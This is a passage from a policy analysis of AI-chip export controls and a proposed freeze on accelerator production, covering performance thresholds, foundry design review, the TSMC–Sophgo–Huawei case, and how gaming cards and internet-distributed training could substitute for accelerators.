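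**HBM** is a better test than TPP because it identifies the H20, which TPP misses, and excludes the gaming card. US law also defines it clearly. BIS divides a memory product's bandwidth by its area and controls anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A recent HBM stack reaches about 7, while the graphics memory on an RTX 5090 reaches about 0.7. Both are so far from the limit that small design changes wouldn't move either across it, which is not true of the TPP limits. But this control covers only HBM sold as memory. Once a company has packaged the HBM with a processor, whether the product is controlled depends on the processor's TPP and performance density.

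The Xeon Max and the first Groq and Cerebras chips remain exceptions. The L4 is another, because Nvidia made it for running AI models in data centres but gave it no HBM.

**Memory bandwidth** sorts all nine chips correctly if the threshold is about 2,500 gigabytes per second. But with only nine chips, it's easy to find a threshold that works after seeing their figures. This one would miss the A100, whose faster version reaches about 2,000, and the L4, at 300. It would also miss any accelerator that keeps its working memory on the processor die, since BIS's definition covers only DRAM.

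US officials have already used bandwidth to restrict exports of the H20. In April 2025 they told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth, to China, although they began to grant licences a few months later. But designers can fit a chip under a bandwidth limit too. Nvidia developed another chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, which uses graphics memory instead of HBM.

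The January 2026 rule uses TPP and memory bandwidth together to separate older accelerators from newer ones, rather than accelerators from other chips. BIS used to refuse most applications to send accelerators to China, but it now considers them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for this review, but Nvidia's B200 does not. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, within half a per cent of the limit.

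The applicant must also report link bandwidth, the amount of memory in the package and peak power use. An independent US laboratory must then test a sample of each shipment to confirm the TPP, bandwidth and memory figures. Outsiders can apparently check all these markers once a chip exists, but that doesn't establish whether a foundry could check them before making it.

Combining markers reduces the errors. A rule blocking chips that have both HBM and a TPP of at least 1,600 would block the B200, H100 and H20 and allow the gaming card, Thor and the larger Intel processor. Scher and colleagues have roughly this in mind when they call AI chips easy to tell apart. The rule would still wrongly block the Xeon Max, and raising the TPP limit wouldn't help, because the Xeon Max and the H20 have about the same TPP. The rule would also allow every accelerator without HBM.

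### How quickly a fixed limit goes out of date

US export controls have had this problem before. Until 2006, they used a measure of computer speed that included operations on short numbers, and makers of cheap processors had added circuits for those operations to handle sound and video. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old measure overstated how useful the machines were for scientific computing by up to a factor of two, and the government replaced it.

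Matrix arithmetic is now spreading in the same way. In 2025 Apple followed Intel in adding matrix units to the graphics cores of its phone and computer chips. One of the 2022 limits was out of date within about a year. Besides 3A090, BIS created a lower category, with lighter controls, that began at 8 trillion operations per second, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). In 2023 Apple rated the AI block of its new phone chip at 35 trillion.

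The main limit of 4,800 has lasted longer, but some general-purpose chips have reached it:

- Nvidia's top gaming card had a TPP of about 2,300 in 2020, 5,300 in 2022 and 6,700 in early 2025. It passed 4,800 within one generation.
- Tesla's car chip of 2019 had a TPP of about 590. Thor has about seven times as much and needs only another 17 per cent to lose its exemption.
- A phone chip like the A17 Pro would need about 14 times its present TPP. If phone chips doubled their TPP every two years, they would take seven or eight years to get there.

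So phone chips will stay below the threshold for most of a decade, but car computers may stay below it for only one more generation. These estimates assume that chip designs keep improving, which they might not do under a treaty that also restricted research into faster AI chips.

Regulators normally deal with this by raising the limit. BIS can do this because its aim is to keep China behind, and a chip that was dangerous to sell in 2022 matters less once American companies have something seven times faster. That reasoning doesn't apply to a freeze, because an A100 can do as much arithmetic in 2030 as it could in 2020, and better algorithms will let its owner do more with it. Raising the limit to spare new car chips would let foundries make A100-class accelerators again, while leaving it in place would make more and more ordinary products illegal to make.

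Alternatively, the limit could stay where it is, and the makers of ordinary chips could design to fit it. This already works for gaming chips. Nvidia's RTX 5090D, made for China, has the same number of graphics cores as the RTX 5090, but Nvidia cut its AI performance by 29 per cent, which brings its TPP to about 4,750. It plays games about as fast as the original. Apple and Intel could presumably make similar cuts, since most of what people do on a laptop or a server doesn't depend on matrix arithmetic. Carmakers would find it harder, because a self-driving car needs that arithmetic to detect the road.

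## Whether a foundry can tell what a design does

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is easy to calculate from its datasheet or measure on a finished sample, but a foundry deciding whether to accept an order may have neither. It has the design file, knowledge of its own process, and whatever the customer has told it. From these it can establish some of what it needs to know with certainty, but it has to infer the rest or take it on trust.

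### What the foundry knows and what it infers

| Fact about the chip | How the foundry learns it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | It runs the process | Certain |
| Die area | From the design file, and again from the wafer | Certain |
| Transistor count | Node density times die area | Approximate, usually too high |
| Dies and memory in the package | By doing the packaging | Certain, but only if it does the packaging |
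| Function | From the layout and the customer's description | Inferred |
| Arithmetic rate | From the arithmetic units and the likely clock speed | Inferred |
| Final use | From the customer, and from checks on the customer | Inferred, mostly from outside the design |

A chip's layout determines what the chip does, so a foundry could in principle work out the function from the layout. Programmable logic chips are an exception, because the buyer configures them after purchase.

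The arithmetic rate depends on the number of multiply-and-add units, the length of the numbers they handle and the clock speed. The layout fixes the first two. It also limits the clock speed, and the foundry could estimate that limit because it knows how fast its transistors switch. But a chipmaker can disable part of a die after fabrication, as Nvidia apparently did to make the H20 from the H100's die. A foundry that read this layout perfectly would calculate the H100's TPP for both products, which is more than six times the H20's real figure.

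A foundry can tell even less about a chip's final use from its design. Nvidia builds a data-centre card and a gaming card around the same die, so a foundry could not tell from the layout alone whether the US exemption for chips outside data centres applies, however skilled its engineers are.

### Why BIS doesn't rely on design files

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave three reasons why a foundry may be unable to determine a chip's performance. The foundry's contract with the customer may forbid it to analyse the design file. Even if the contract allows this, judging performance from the file can be hard. And if another company packages the dies, it may combine them into something faster than the foundry expected.

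BIS didn't publish any tests to support these findings, and it worded them cautiously, writing that contracts "could" prohibit analysis and that assessing a file "can be challenging". It also wrote that analysing the file would make a chip's use and performance clearer. BIS therefore claims only that foundries can't be relied on to read design files under current contracts, not that the files are unreadable.

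The contractual obstacle is probably the easiest to remove, because a government could override confidentiality clauses by law. The foundry already has the design file and runs software over every shape in it, to check that the process can print the pattern and to correct for the way light spreads at the edges of the masks. The clauses restrict what else the foundry may look for. Designers have good reason to want them, since a foundry's other customers are often their competitors. Samsung and Intel also design chips themselves, so their foundry customers may be handing plans to a direct rival.

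Examining each die more closely can only partly solve the problem of customers combining dies later. A small die with few arithmetic units might be a complete product or one-tenth of an accelerator. The layout offers some evidence, because a die meant to sit beside others needs many closely spaced connections to them. But ordinary server processors also consist of several joined dies, and the layout of one die doesn't show how many the customer will put in each package.

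BIS therefore relies on process node and transistor count instead. Since November 2026, however, a low count no longer helps untrusted designers with ties to China.

### What a layout shows

AI accelerators should be among the easier chips to recognise from a layout because they repeat the same circuit many times. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024), a paper on automating accelerator design, describes a typical one as arrays of processing elements, each with multiply-and-add units and a few registers to hold the numbers in use.

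The TPP formula indicates roughly how many multiply-and-add units a foundry would have to find. A TPP of 4,800 on 8-bit numbers requires 300 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second. At two billion clock cycles per second, that is 150,000 steps per cycle, so the die needs about 150,000 8-bit units, or fewer units that handle longer numbers. Tesla's 2019 car chip has 18,432 8-bit units. The H100 can do about 540,000 8-bit steps per cycle.

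A design file can make repeated blocks easy to count. The common GDSII format lets a designer define a block once and list the positions of its copies. A designer can remove this structure before sending the file, but the repeated pattern of shapes remains.

On-chip memory is even easier to recognise because it consists of millions of identical cells in dense rectangles, and foundries normally develop the basic cell for each node themselves. A foundry could therefore measure how much of a die is memory without knowing anything about the rest of the design.

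The foundry can also look for a connection to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An HBM stack exchanges data over at least 1,024 lines, so the processor needs a wide, regular interface near the edge of the die. A foundry shipping bare dies could often tell from this interface that a processor is meant to use HBM, even if it never sees the memory. A designer could avoid detection by putting the interface on a separate die, and the foundry could not identify an accelerator without HBM this way.

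With these features, a reviewer could estimate a chip's TPP without relying on the designer's word. The estimate would be good enough to classify phone chips and flagship accelerators, which are so far from the US limit of 4,800 that a 20 per cent error in the clock speed wouldn't matter. The same error could put Nvidia's Thor car chip on the wrong side of the limit.

### Research on recovering a circuit's function

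Researchers have worked for decades on ways to work out what a circuit does, mostly to detect stolen designs or malicious additions. They often start with a finished chip, which they must strip layer by layer and photograph under an electron microscope. A foundry can skip this because it has the layout file. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of such research, lists ReGDS, a program that converts a layout file in the GDSII format into a netlist, the list of gates and their connections.

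Working out what a design does from its netlist is harder. *AppGNN* (2022) explains that the software for turning a designer's description into gates usually discards the information about where each sub-circuit begins and ends. This leaves a very long list of connected gates, without labels to show which ones belong together or what they do.

Older programs try to restore the boundaries between modules by looking for repeated strips of logic, each handling one bit of a number, and grouping them. Others cut the netlist into candidate pieces and compare each with a library of known circuits, according to the overview *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022).

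*ReIGNN* (2021) divides the remaining work into recovering the datapath, which does the arithmetic, and recovering the control logic, which decides what happens at each step. A reviewer mostly needs the datapath to recognise an accelerator.

Newer methods use neural networks. The best documented is GNN-RE, which works roughly as follows:

1. The program turns the netlist into a graph in which each gate is a point and each wire is a link.
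2. It describes each gate by its number of inputs and outputs, the types of gates within two links of it, and whether it connects to the circuit's external inputs or outputs.
3. The network combines this information with that of neighbouring gates.
4. It labels each gate with the kind of sub-circuit it probably belongs to, such as a multiplier or an adder.

*Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* reports that over 80 per cent of gates are labelled correctly. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong Code, Right Structure*, report better results on a set of 37 small arithmetic circuits, 22 of which were used for training. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed gates and wrongly labelled ones. GNN-RE scored 97 per cent with every gate weighted equally and 90 per cent with every type of sub-circuit weighted equally.

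Cai and colleagues then changed how the test circuits were built, for example by rearranging the adders inside a multiplier, but kept their functions the same. The score for gates fell to 93 per cent, while the score for types barely changed. Training on more varied designs written by a language model raised both scores to about 94 per cent. This matters at a foundry because every designer may build a multiplier differently, and a program has to recognise ones it has never seen.

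These circuits are tiny compared with an accelerator. The 22 training circuits contained 58,036 gates, an average of about 2,600 each. If three-quarters of the H100's 80 billion transistors were memory and the rest formed simple four-transistor gates, it would have five billion gates, nearly two million times as many as the average training circuit. Cai and colleagues also prepared their circuits for a 90-nanometre process, which is many generations behind the leading edge.

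*RELIC-GNN* (2025) claims that its method works on netlists with millions of gates. But the method identifies the registers that hold a chip's control state, which is a different task from finding multipliers. A netlist of that size is also only about a thousandth the size of an H100's.

I don't think the gap in size is the main problem, though. A single 8-bit multiplier takes only a few hundred gates, so the circuits in these experiments are about the size of an accelerator's basic unit. A reviewer would only need to recognise one multiply-and-add unit and count its copies, rather than label all five billion gates.

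The bigger gap is that the experiments don't show whether a program can distinguish an accelerator from a gaming card or a server processor, which also contain many multipliers. They show only that it can usually recognise a multiplier. No one appears to have published an attempt to pick out AI accelerators from a mixed set of real commercial designs. Designers can also disguise what a circuit does, but Cai and colleagues did not build their test circuits to mislead anyone.

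The research has stayed small partly because researchers lack real designs. Cai and colleagues used a language model because companies keep their designs secret and labelling them by hand is expensive. This is less of a problem for TSMC, which holds the layouts of thousands of commercial products and knows what many of them turned out to be. If its customers or a government allowed it, TSMC could probably train a much better recognition program than any university could.

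### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

The best-known case of a foundry making chips for the wrong customer involves Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI processors. TSMC manufactured the original Ascend 910. It stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 after US sanctions, according to Li in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*.

In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not then on the US list of restricted companies. A letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) describes Sophgo as a front company that ordered the dies as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. The letter values the wafers at roughly $500 million, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis.

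In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC notified the US Commerce Department. Press reports differ on how much TSMC had noticed for itself. Li, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that TSMC went to the authorities after receiving a suspicious order for a chip that resembled the Huawei processor. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* credits TechInsights with discovering the resemblance.

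Sophgo denied the accusation, saying that it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and that it complied with US export controls (Clarke, *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*).

The most specific estimate of the number of dies comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, unnamed government officials told the center that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. Neither TSMC nor Huawei seems to have confirmed the figure. Dividing the $500 million estimate by two million dies gives a price of about $250 per die.

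TSMC dies continued to appear in Huawei's processors after TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. In October 2025, TechInsights said it had found them in several samples of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's next processor, along with an older type of HBM. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the samples also contained parts from Samsung and SK Hynix.

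TSMC has suspended shipments to Sophgo and, according to the House committee's August 2026 letter, cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (TrendForce, 2025) cites an April 2025 Reuters report that TSMC could face a US penalty of more than $1 billion. The committee's letter still called the penalty "potential", and neither TSMC nor the US government appears to have announced a fine or settlement since.

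The case also led to the foundry presumption of January 2025. Until BIS gave the presumption its own licence requirement in November 2026, it was unclear how far it still applied. In a letter for the minority of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that foundries might again be able to make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries. The House committee wrote in its letter that, as far as it knew, foundries had followed the rule.

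### Was the problem the design or the customer?

TSMC clearly failed to find out who would receive the chips. Understanding the design perfectly would not have shown TSMC that the dies were going to Huawei. The design might not even have looked suspicious, since Sophgo was a known AI chip developer and could plausibly order an accelerator.

But reading the design correctly could still have stopped the order. Sophgo is Chinese, and an AI chip above the US performance limits needed a licence for China whoever the final user was. The House letter calls the dies "controlled", which implies they were above those limits. It also says that, before the 2025 rule, Chinese companies and their front companies could lie to a foundry about both the chip's specifications and its end user. TSMC could therefore have caught the order by checking either the customer or the chip.

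TSMC also had an unusual advantage because it had made the original Ascend 910 and presumably still had that design on file. If the new die resembled the old one as closely as the press reports suggest, comparing the two files might have alerted TSMC before production started. This would have been much easier than working out what an unknown circuit does.

TSMC has not published an account of what its engineers saw. They may have missed the resemblance, had no permission to look for it, or noticed it only after most of the dies had shipped. The case shows that a leading foundry delivered a very large number of AI dies without an effective check on either the design or the customer, but it doesn't show that foundries can't read designs.

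For a selective freeze, the lie about specifications matters more than the lie about Huawei. The freeze would ban accelerators for every customer, so a foundry that correctly identified an order as an accelerator wouldn't need to know which company was behind it. Customer checks would also catch less, because even companies with a clean record would have a reason to misdescribe their chips.

### What a stronger review would need

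The most useful change would be to give reviewers more than the layout. A designer already has the hardware description from which its software produced the netlist and the layout. If the law required designers to hand over all three, reviewers could read the description and check that it matched the layout, instead of having to recover the chip's function from billions of shapes. Designers routinely run programs that make similar comparisons to catch their own mistakes. Foundries could refuse to make masks for any large design that came without these files.

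The reviewer would also need the packaging plan, including how many dies and memory stacks go into each product. Someone would then have to compare the number of dies that left the foundry with the number of finished packages. This could have helped in the Sophgo case if the checks had also covered where the packages went.

The foundry's engineers know the process best, but they work for a company that loses revenue when it refuses an order, and some foundries compete with their customers. Government inspectors would have no commercial interest, but Nvidia might object to Chinese inspectors reading its designs, and Huawei might object to American ones. A joint team working inside the foundry, or an independent laboratory that both governments accept, seems more realistic. Either would need engineers who know advanced chip design and agree not to work for a competitor for some years afterwards.

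A laboratory could check the paperwork by testing finished samples. It could run matrix multiplications at each number length to find the chip's highest speed. It would also have to establish whether a customer could turn any disabled units back on. It could then open a few samples, as TechInsights did with Huawei's processors, and check that the dies matched the approved layout. The inspectors should choose the samples from the production line themselves, since a dishonest designer could send the laboratory a slower version.

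Testing after delivery is too late to prevent a violation. TechInsights, for example, found the TSMC die only after Huawei had the processors. But designers normally test a small first batch before they order in volume, and a foundry could hold back volume production until the laboratory had tested that batch too. The extra test would add some delay, though probably less than the months it takes to make the wafers.

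Designers would accept such a review more readily if it exposed little of their work. The files could stay at the foundry on a computer with no outside connection. A program could read them and report only a few totals, such as the number of multiply-and-add units, the amount of on-chip memory and the number of HBM interfaces. Inspectors from both countries could examine the program's code without seeing any customer's design. They could also record a digital fingerprint of each approved file, so that the foundry could make masks only from a matching file.

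Most of these pieces exist separately, but nobody seems to have combined them into a working review. TSMC could run a trial without a treaty or a halt in production by testing a recognition program on past designs whose use it already knows and publishing only the error rates. The trial would include chips that thresholds classify poorly, such as gaming cards, car computers and large server processors.

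## How much AI computing the permitted chips would still supply

Suppose every foundry could recognise AI accelerators and refused to make them. The foundries would still make gaming cards, phone chips and server processors, all of which can do AI calculations. If buyers can get enough of these chips at a price they can afford, a selective freeze makes AI computing more expensive but doesn't stop it from growing.

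### Matching 1,000 H100s

A cluster of 1,000 H100s is small for the AI industry, since Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre at roughly 700,000. But it is more than sixty times the size of the largest undeclared cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows, so a freeze ought to stop people from building new clusters of this size. The table shows how many chips of other types it would take to match the cluster's combined total processing performance (TPP).

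| Chip | Number needed | Total memory | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, accelerator | 1,000 | 80 TB | 0.7 MW | $30 million |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, gaming card | about 2,400 | 76 TB | 1.4 MW | $4.7 million |
| Nvidia RTX 5080, gaming card | about 4,400 | 70 TB | 1.6 MW | $4.4 million |
| Intel Xeon 6980P, server | 2,400–3,800 | Sold separately | 1.2–1.9 MW | $29–47 million |
| Apple A17 Pro, in a phone | about 45,000 | 360 TB | Under 0.5 MW | $45 million |

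The H100 price of $30,000 comes from If Anyone Builds It. The others are the makers' launch or list prices, and shops have often charged more for the gaming cards. The power figures cover only the chips or cards, and the one for the phone is a guess. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 1,000 H100s use about one megawatt when servers and cooling are included. The Intel range again depends on the clock speed.

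Gaming cards are by far the cheapest substitute. A freeze that kept the US limit of 4,800 would allow the RTX 5080 but not the RTX 5090. One that blocked only chips with HBM would allow both, along with the Intel processor. Phones are a poor way to buy AI computing. A hundred million phones with Apple's chip could together do as much arithmetic per second as 2.2 million H100s, but they would be spread among a hundred million owners and run on batteries.

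TPP makes the gaming cards look better for training than they are. When a chip multiplies 16-bit numbers in training, engineers usually want it to add up the products in 32-bit precision so that rounding errors don't build up. Nvidia's gaming cards do this at half speed, so by Nvidia's specifications an RTX 5090 performs about 210 trillion operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100. Matching 1,000 H100s in this mode takes about 4,700 RTX 5090s or 8,800 RTX 5080s.

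Either set of cards would cost around $9 million, less than a third of the price of the H100s. The RTX 5090s would draw two megawatts more than the H100s, which at ten cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $1.8 million a year. The buyer would also need almost 600 eight-card machines instead of 125. These costs reduce the saving, but probably not enough to deter a company that badly wants the computing power.

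### Why equal arithmetic isn't equal usefulness

The gaming cards in the table have nearly as much total memory as the H100s and about a quarter more total memory bandwidth, but each card has only a small share of each.

A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, a number in the model that training adjusts. Those bytes store the parameter, the latest correction to it, and running averages of past corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes before any text is processed. That would fill the memory of 14 H100s, 35 RTX 5090s or 70 RTX 5080s. Engineers can move some of this data into a computer's ordinary memory, but this slows training.

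Chips that share a model have to exchange results constantly, and their arithmetic units sit idle while the data travels. An RTX 5090 has only about a seventh of the H100's link bandwidth, because it uses the computer's general-purpose connection. Data moves even more slowly between machines.

The ordinary way of training is far too slow over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each exchange of corrections would take about eight days, and training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

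Researchers have found several ways to send less:

- Each site can train alone for many steps before it shares anything. In one experiment, sites went 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.
- Sites can round off their corrections or send only the largest ones, and save the remainder for later.
- Each machine can hold a few layers of the model and pass its results to the next. As a model gets wider, the arithmetic in a layer grows with the square of the width while the data passed on grows only in proportion, so large models suffer less from slow links.

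These methods waste some computing. With the first one, going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing. Epoch AI estimates that if that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

Someone who owned 4,700 gaming cards could put them in one building and connect them with ordinary data-centre network equipment, which is much faster than the internet.

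### A stockpile of gaming cards

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines how much AI computing Chinese buyers could get from consumer GPUs. It reviews the technical literature, draws on interviews with distributed computing experts, and simulates three attempts to stockpile the cards up to 2035.

The study estimates that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and deliver three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. The two ways of counting above give almost the same range. A data-centre chip would train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. At a tenth of the price and a third of the speed, the cards would still be cheaper for training, at least before the cost of housing and connecting them.

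The permitted chips are awkward to use. Many are the wrong shape for server racks, the driver software causes problems, and Nvidia's licence terms limit support and warranty in data centres. IAPS thinks a substantial engineering effort could deal with all of these problems. It also cites reports that Chinese workshops already refit gaming cards for AI, for example with larger memory chips.

Over ten years, a well-funded buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards. That would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to match the amount of computing the study expected the then unreleased GPT-5 to use. The buyer would still not keep up with the best American models.

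According to the study, China is unlikely to stockpile gaming cards unless its own AI chips fall short, because its factories should make at least five times as much AI computing as the stockpile would contain. Under a global freeze, those factories couldn't make AI chips either, so China would lose its best reason not to stockpile gaming cards.

### Training runs on ordinary and distant hardware

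Large AI companies already train models across multiple sites. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 each used multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. But these companies have data-centre accelerators and can afford fast private lines between sites. Three smaller projects that trained over the internet are better evidence of what training would be like under a freeze.

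| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Operations | Hardware at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 4.8 × 10²³ | About 160 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 100 graphics cards |

A token is a word or part of one. The operations for Covenant-72B follow from the usual estimate of six per parameter per token.

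*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the three. In each round, up to 20 participants trained separately for 20 minutes, compressed their corrections more than 146-fold, and exchanged them in 70 seconds over connections of at most 500 megabits per second. The chips therefore spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the model scored 67 per cent, slightly above Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, which was trained on nearly twice as much text.

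This is good evidence that distance no longer prevents training, but we can learn little from it about ordinary chips. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, which a freeze would stop foundries from making. Eight B200s have enough memory to hold the whole model and its corrections, while eight RTX 5090s have less than a quarter of the memory needed.

A large training run also doesn't guarantee a good model. Lidin and colleagues also tested Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from 2025 that a group of approved participants trained over the internet. It scored 24 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would average 25 per cent.

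Volunteers have trained small models on home hardware for years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a group that completed a run in 22 days that would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. The best current test is Pluralis-8B, which Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues trained for 40 days in May and June 2026 and describe in *Agora* (2026). They split the model into seven stages, so that a card had to hold only a few layers, and shrank the data passed between stages about a hundredfold. A total of 330 outside machines took part during the run, but no more than about 60 at once.

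The system processed 63 per cent as much text per unit of arithmetic as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. Its final training error was close to that of a conventional reference run, which stopped before the halfway point. The reference run used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't measure any loss of quality caused by the compression.

The cards had a combined peak of 39,749 trillion operations per second, equal to only about 40 H100s. Pluralis, the company behind the project, ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, and those machines alone supplied 30 per cent of the arithmetic. At this pace the network would need three and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the draft treaty bans a training run. An equally efficient network with the computing power of 1,000 H100s would take about 52 days, though nobody has tried this method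 at that size.

The same 1,000-H100 network would need about 70 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025. Doing it in 100 days would take around 1.2 million RTX 5090s. The cards alone would cost about $2.5 billion and draw about 700 megawatts. A government or a large company could pay for that, but the site would be easy to find by satellite if the cards were all in one place.

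A freeze at the US limit would also have affected Pluralis. Its contributors used five models of graphics card, and by Nvidia's specifications all five have a TPP above 4,800, so foundries could not have made any of them. The RTX 5080 would have been legal, but it has only 16 gigabytes of memory, and Avraham and colleagues required at least 24. The RTX 5090D, which Nvidia cut down for China, has 32 gigabytes and a TPP just under the limit, so it would have been legal and had enough memory.

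In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models. Their computing had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI still doubts that they will catch up this decade, because their organisers are unlikely to gather enough chips. Under a freeze, they would only have to reach whatever level of computing is dangerous, rather than catch up with a moving frontier. But much of their growth came from H100s and B200s, and the freeze would cut off the supply of new ones.

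### Running models is much easier

Running a model for a single user depends mostly on memory, as with Nvidia's H20, because the chip has to read the parameters it needs for every token. Apple's M3 Ultra desktop chip has less than a tenth of the H100's TPP, but Apple launched it with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, in a computer that cost about $9,500. If each parameter of DeepSeek-V3 takes four bits, the model needs about 336 gigabytes, which fits in that computer or in five H100s costing $150,000 in total. The model uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the desktop's memory is fast enough for at most 44 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read, though real speeds are lower.

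An accelerator is far more efficient when it serves many people, because it can read the model's parameters once and use them for dozens of answers. Losing accelerators would therefore hurt a company with millions of customers much more than someone running a model at home. Even so, a selective freeze would leave plenty of hardware for running existing models. This is a minor concern for Scher and colleagues, since their treaty allows existing chatbots to continue.

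The distinction between running and training models has become less useful, though. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many problems, score the attempts and adjust the model towards the better ones. Most of the computing can go into the attempts, which only require running the model. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that chips suited to running models therefore also help to create new ones, both through reinforcement learning and by generating synthetic training data.

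This kind of work can also be done over slow links, because the machines making the attempts can use a version of the model that is a few updates old instead of waiting for the newest one. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project described by Epoch AI, improved a 32-billion-parameter model with attempts from more than 800 machines. Those machines used four times as much computing as the ones that adjusted the model. Under a freeze, a developer could keep its old accelerators for the adjustments and make the attempts on new gaming cards.

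### How buyers and designers would respond

AI companies would start buying whatever chips the foundries could still make, and they can afford to outbid gamers. By Epoch AI's figures, the largest data centre cost $35 billion, including the building and its equipment, or about $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing. Enough RTX 5090s to supply the same computing cost about $9,400 for the cards alone. If card prices tripled, many gamers would stop buying them, but AI companies could probably still afford them.

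Designers would then make gaming cards better at AI. IAPS points out that they now have a reason to make these cards bad at it, because companies might otherwise buy them instead of expensive accelerators. IAPS warns that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only way to sell to Chinese AI buyers, and a freeze would make them the only way to sell to any AI buyer.

Nvidia could improve its cards a lot without exceeding the US limit. Its RTX PRO 6000 workstation card uses the same die as the RTX 5090, but it has 96 gigabytes of memory and adds in 32-bit precision at full speed. A card with those two features and a TPP just under 4,800 would do about 30 per cent of an H100's work in training, compared with 11 per cent for the RTX 5080. Nvidia could also add fast links, which the present limits don't restrict. About 3,300 such cards would match 1,000 H100s, and few gamers would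 need the extra features.

Officials could respond by banning each new design as it appeared. In 2023, Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to stay under a limit and still do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (PC Gamer, *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia*). But the government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025. Under a freeze, every card sold during such a delay would add to the permanent supply.

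### Lower limits, slower links and large orders

A government could set the limit at 1,600 from the start instead of 4,800. Matching 1,000 H100s would then take about 10,000 of the best permitted chips instead of 3,300. More chips need more connections, so the real penalty would be more than threefold. But the lower limit would also end production of mid-range gaming cards and the computers in self-driving cars.

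Limiting the memory on graphics cards would probably do less harm. Most games run well with 16 gigabytes, and a card with that much could not have joined the Pluralis run. The limit couldn't extend to all computers, since databases and video editing need far more memory. Engineers might get around the limit by splitting models into smaller pieces, though that would slow the models down.

Capping the links between chips is a more popular idea. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found that five include limits on bandwidth or delay, while only one has export controls on non-AI chips. The version of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website would let inspectors restrict links, arithmetic rates, memory bandwidth and number formats in declared data centres.

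That could work where inspectors control the building, but it's much less useful as a rule for gaming cards. A cap would be worth having because it would stop Nvidia from adding accelerator-style links to them, but it couldn't be set low enough to prevent training over the internet. Pluralis accepted contributors with download speeds of 200 megabits per second. A gaming card's ordinary connection to its own computer is thousands of times faster, and games need much of that speed.

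The remaining options are to monitor who buys the chips and to cap how many are sold. IAPS recommends that the US government monitor sales of gaming cards to countries of concern and require exporters to investigate suspicious customers. It would keep the legal distinction between gaming and data-centre chips for now, because it knows of no technical definition that designers couldn't get around. The January 2026 rule caps a company's sales of a given accelerator to China at half its sales of that product to US customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy to China*.

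IAPS estimates that better policy and enforcement would cut a Chinese stockpile by "half an order of magnitude", or about two-thirds. At that rate, a buyer who wanted a million cards would still get more than 300,000.

Tracking large orders wouldn't affect volunteers who each own one card, but so far there aren't many of them. Over 40 days, machines at 612 internet addresses asked to join the Pluralis run. If the company had admitted them all at once, and their cards had been as fast as the average in its network, together they could have done about as much arithmetic as 250 H100s.

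## What a selective and a wholesale freeze would cost

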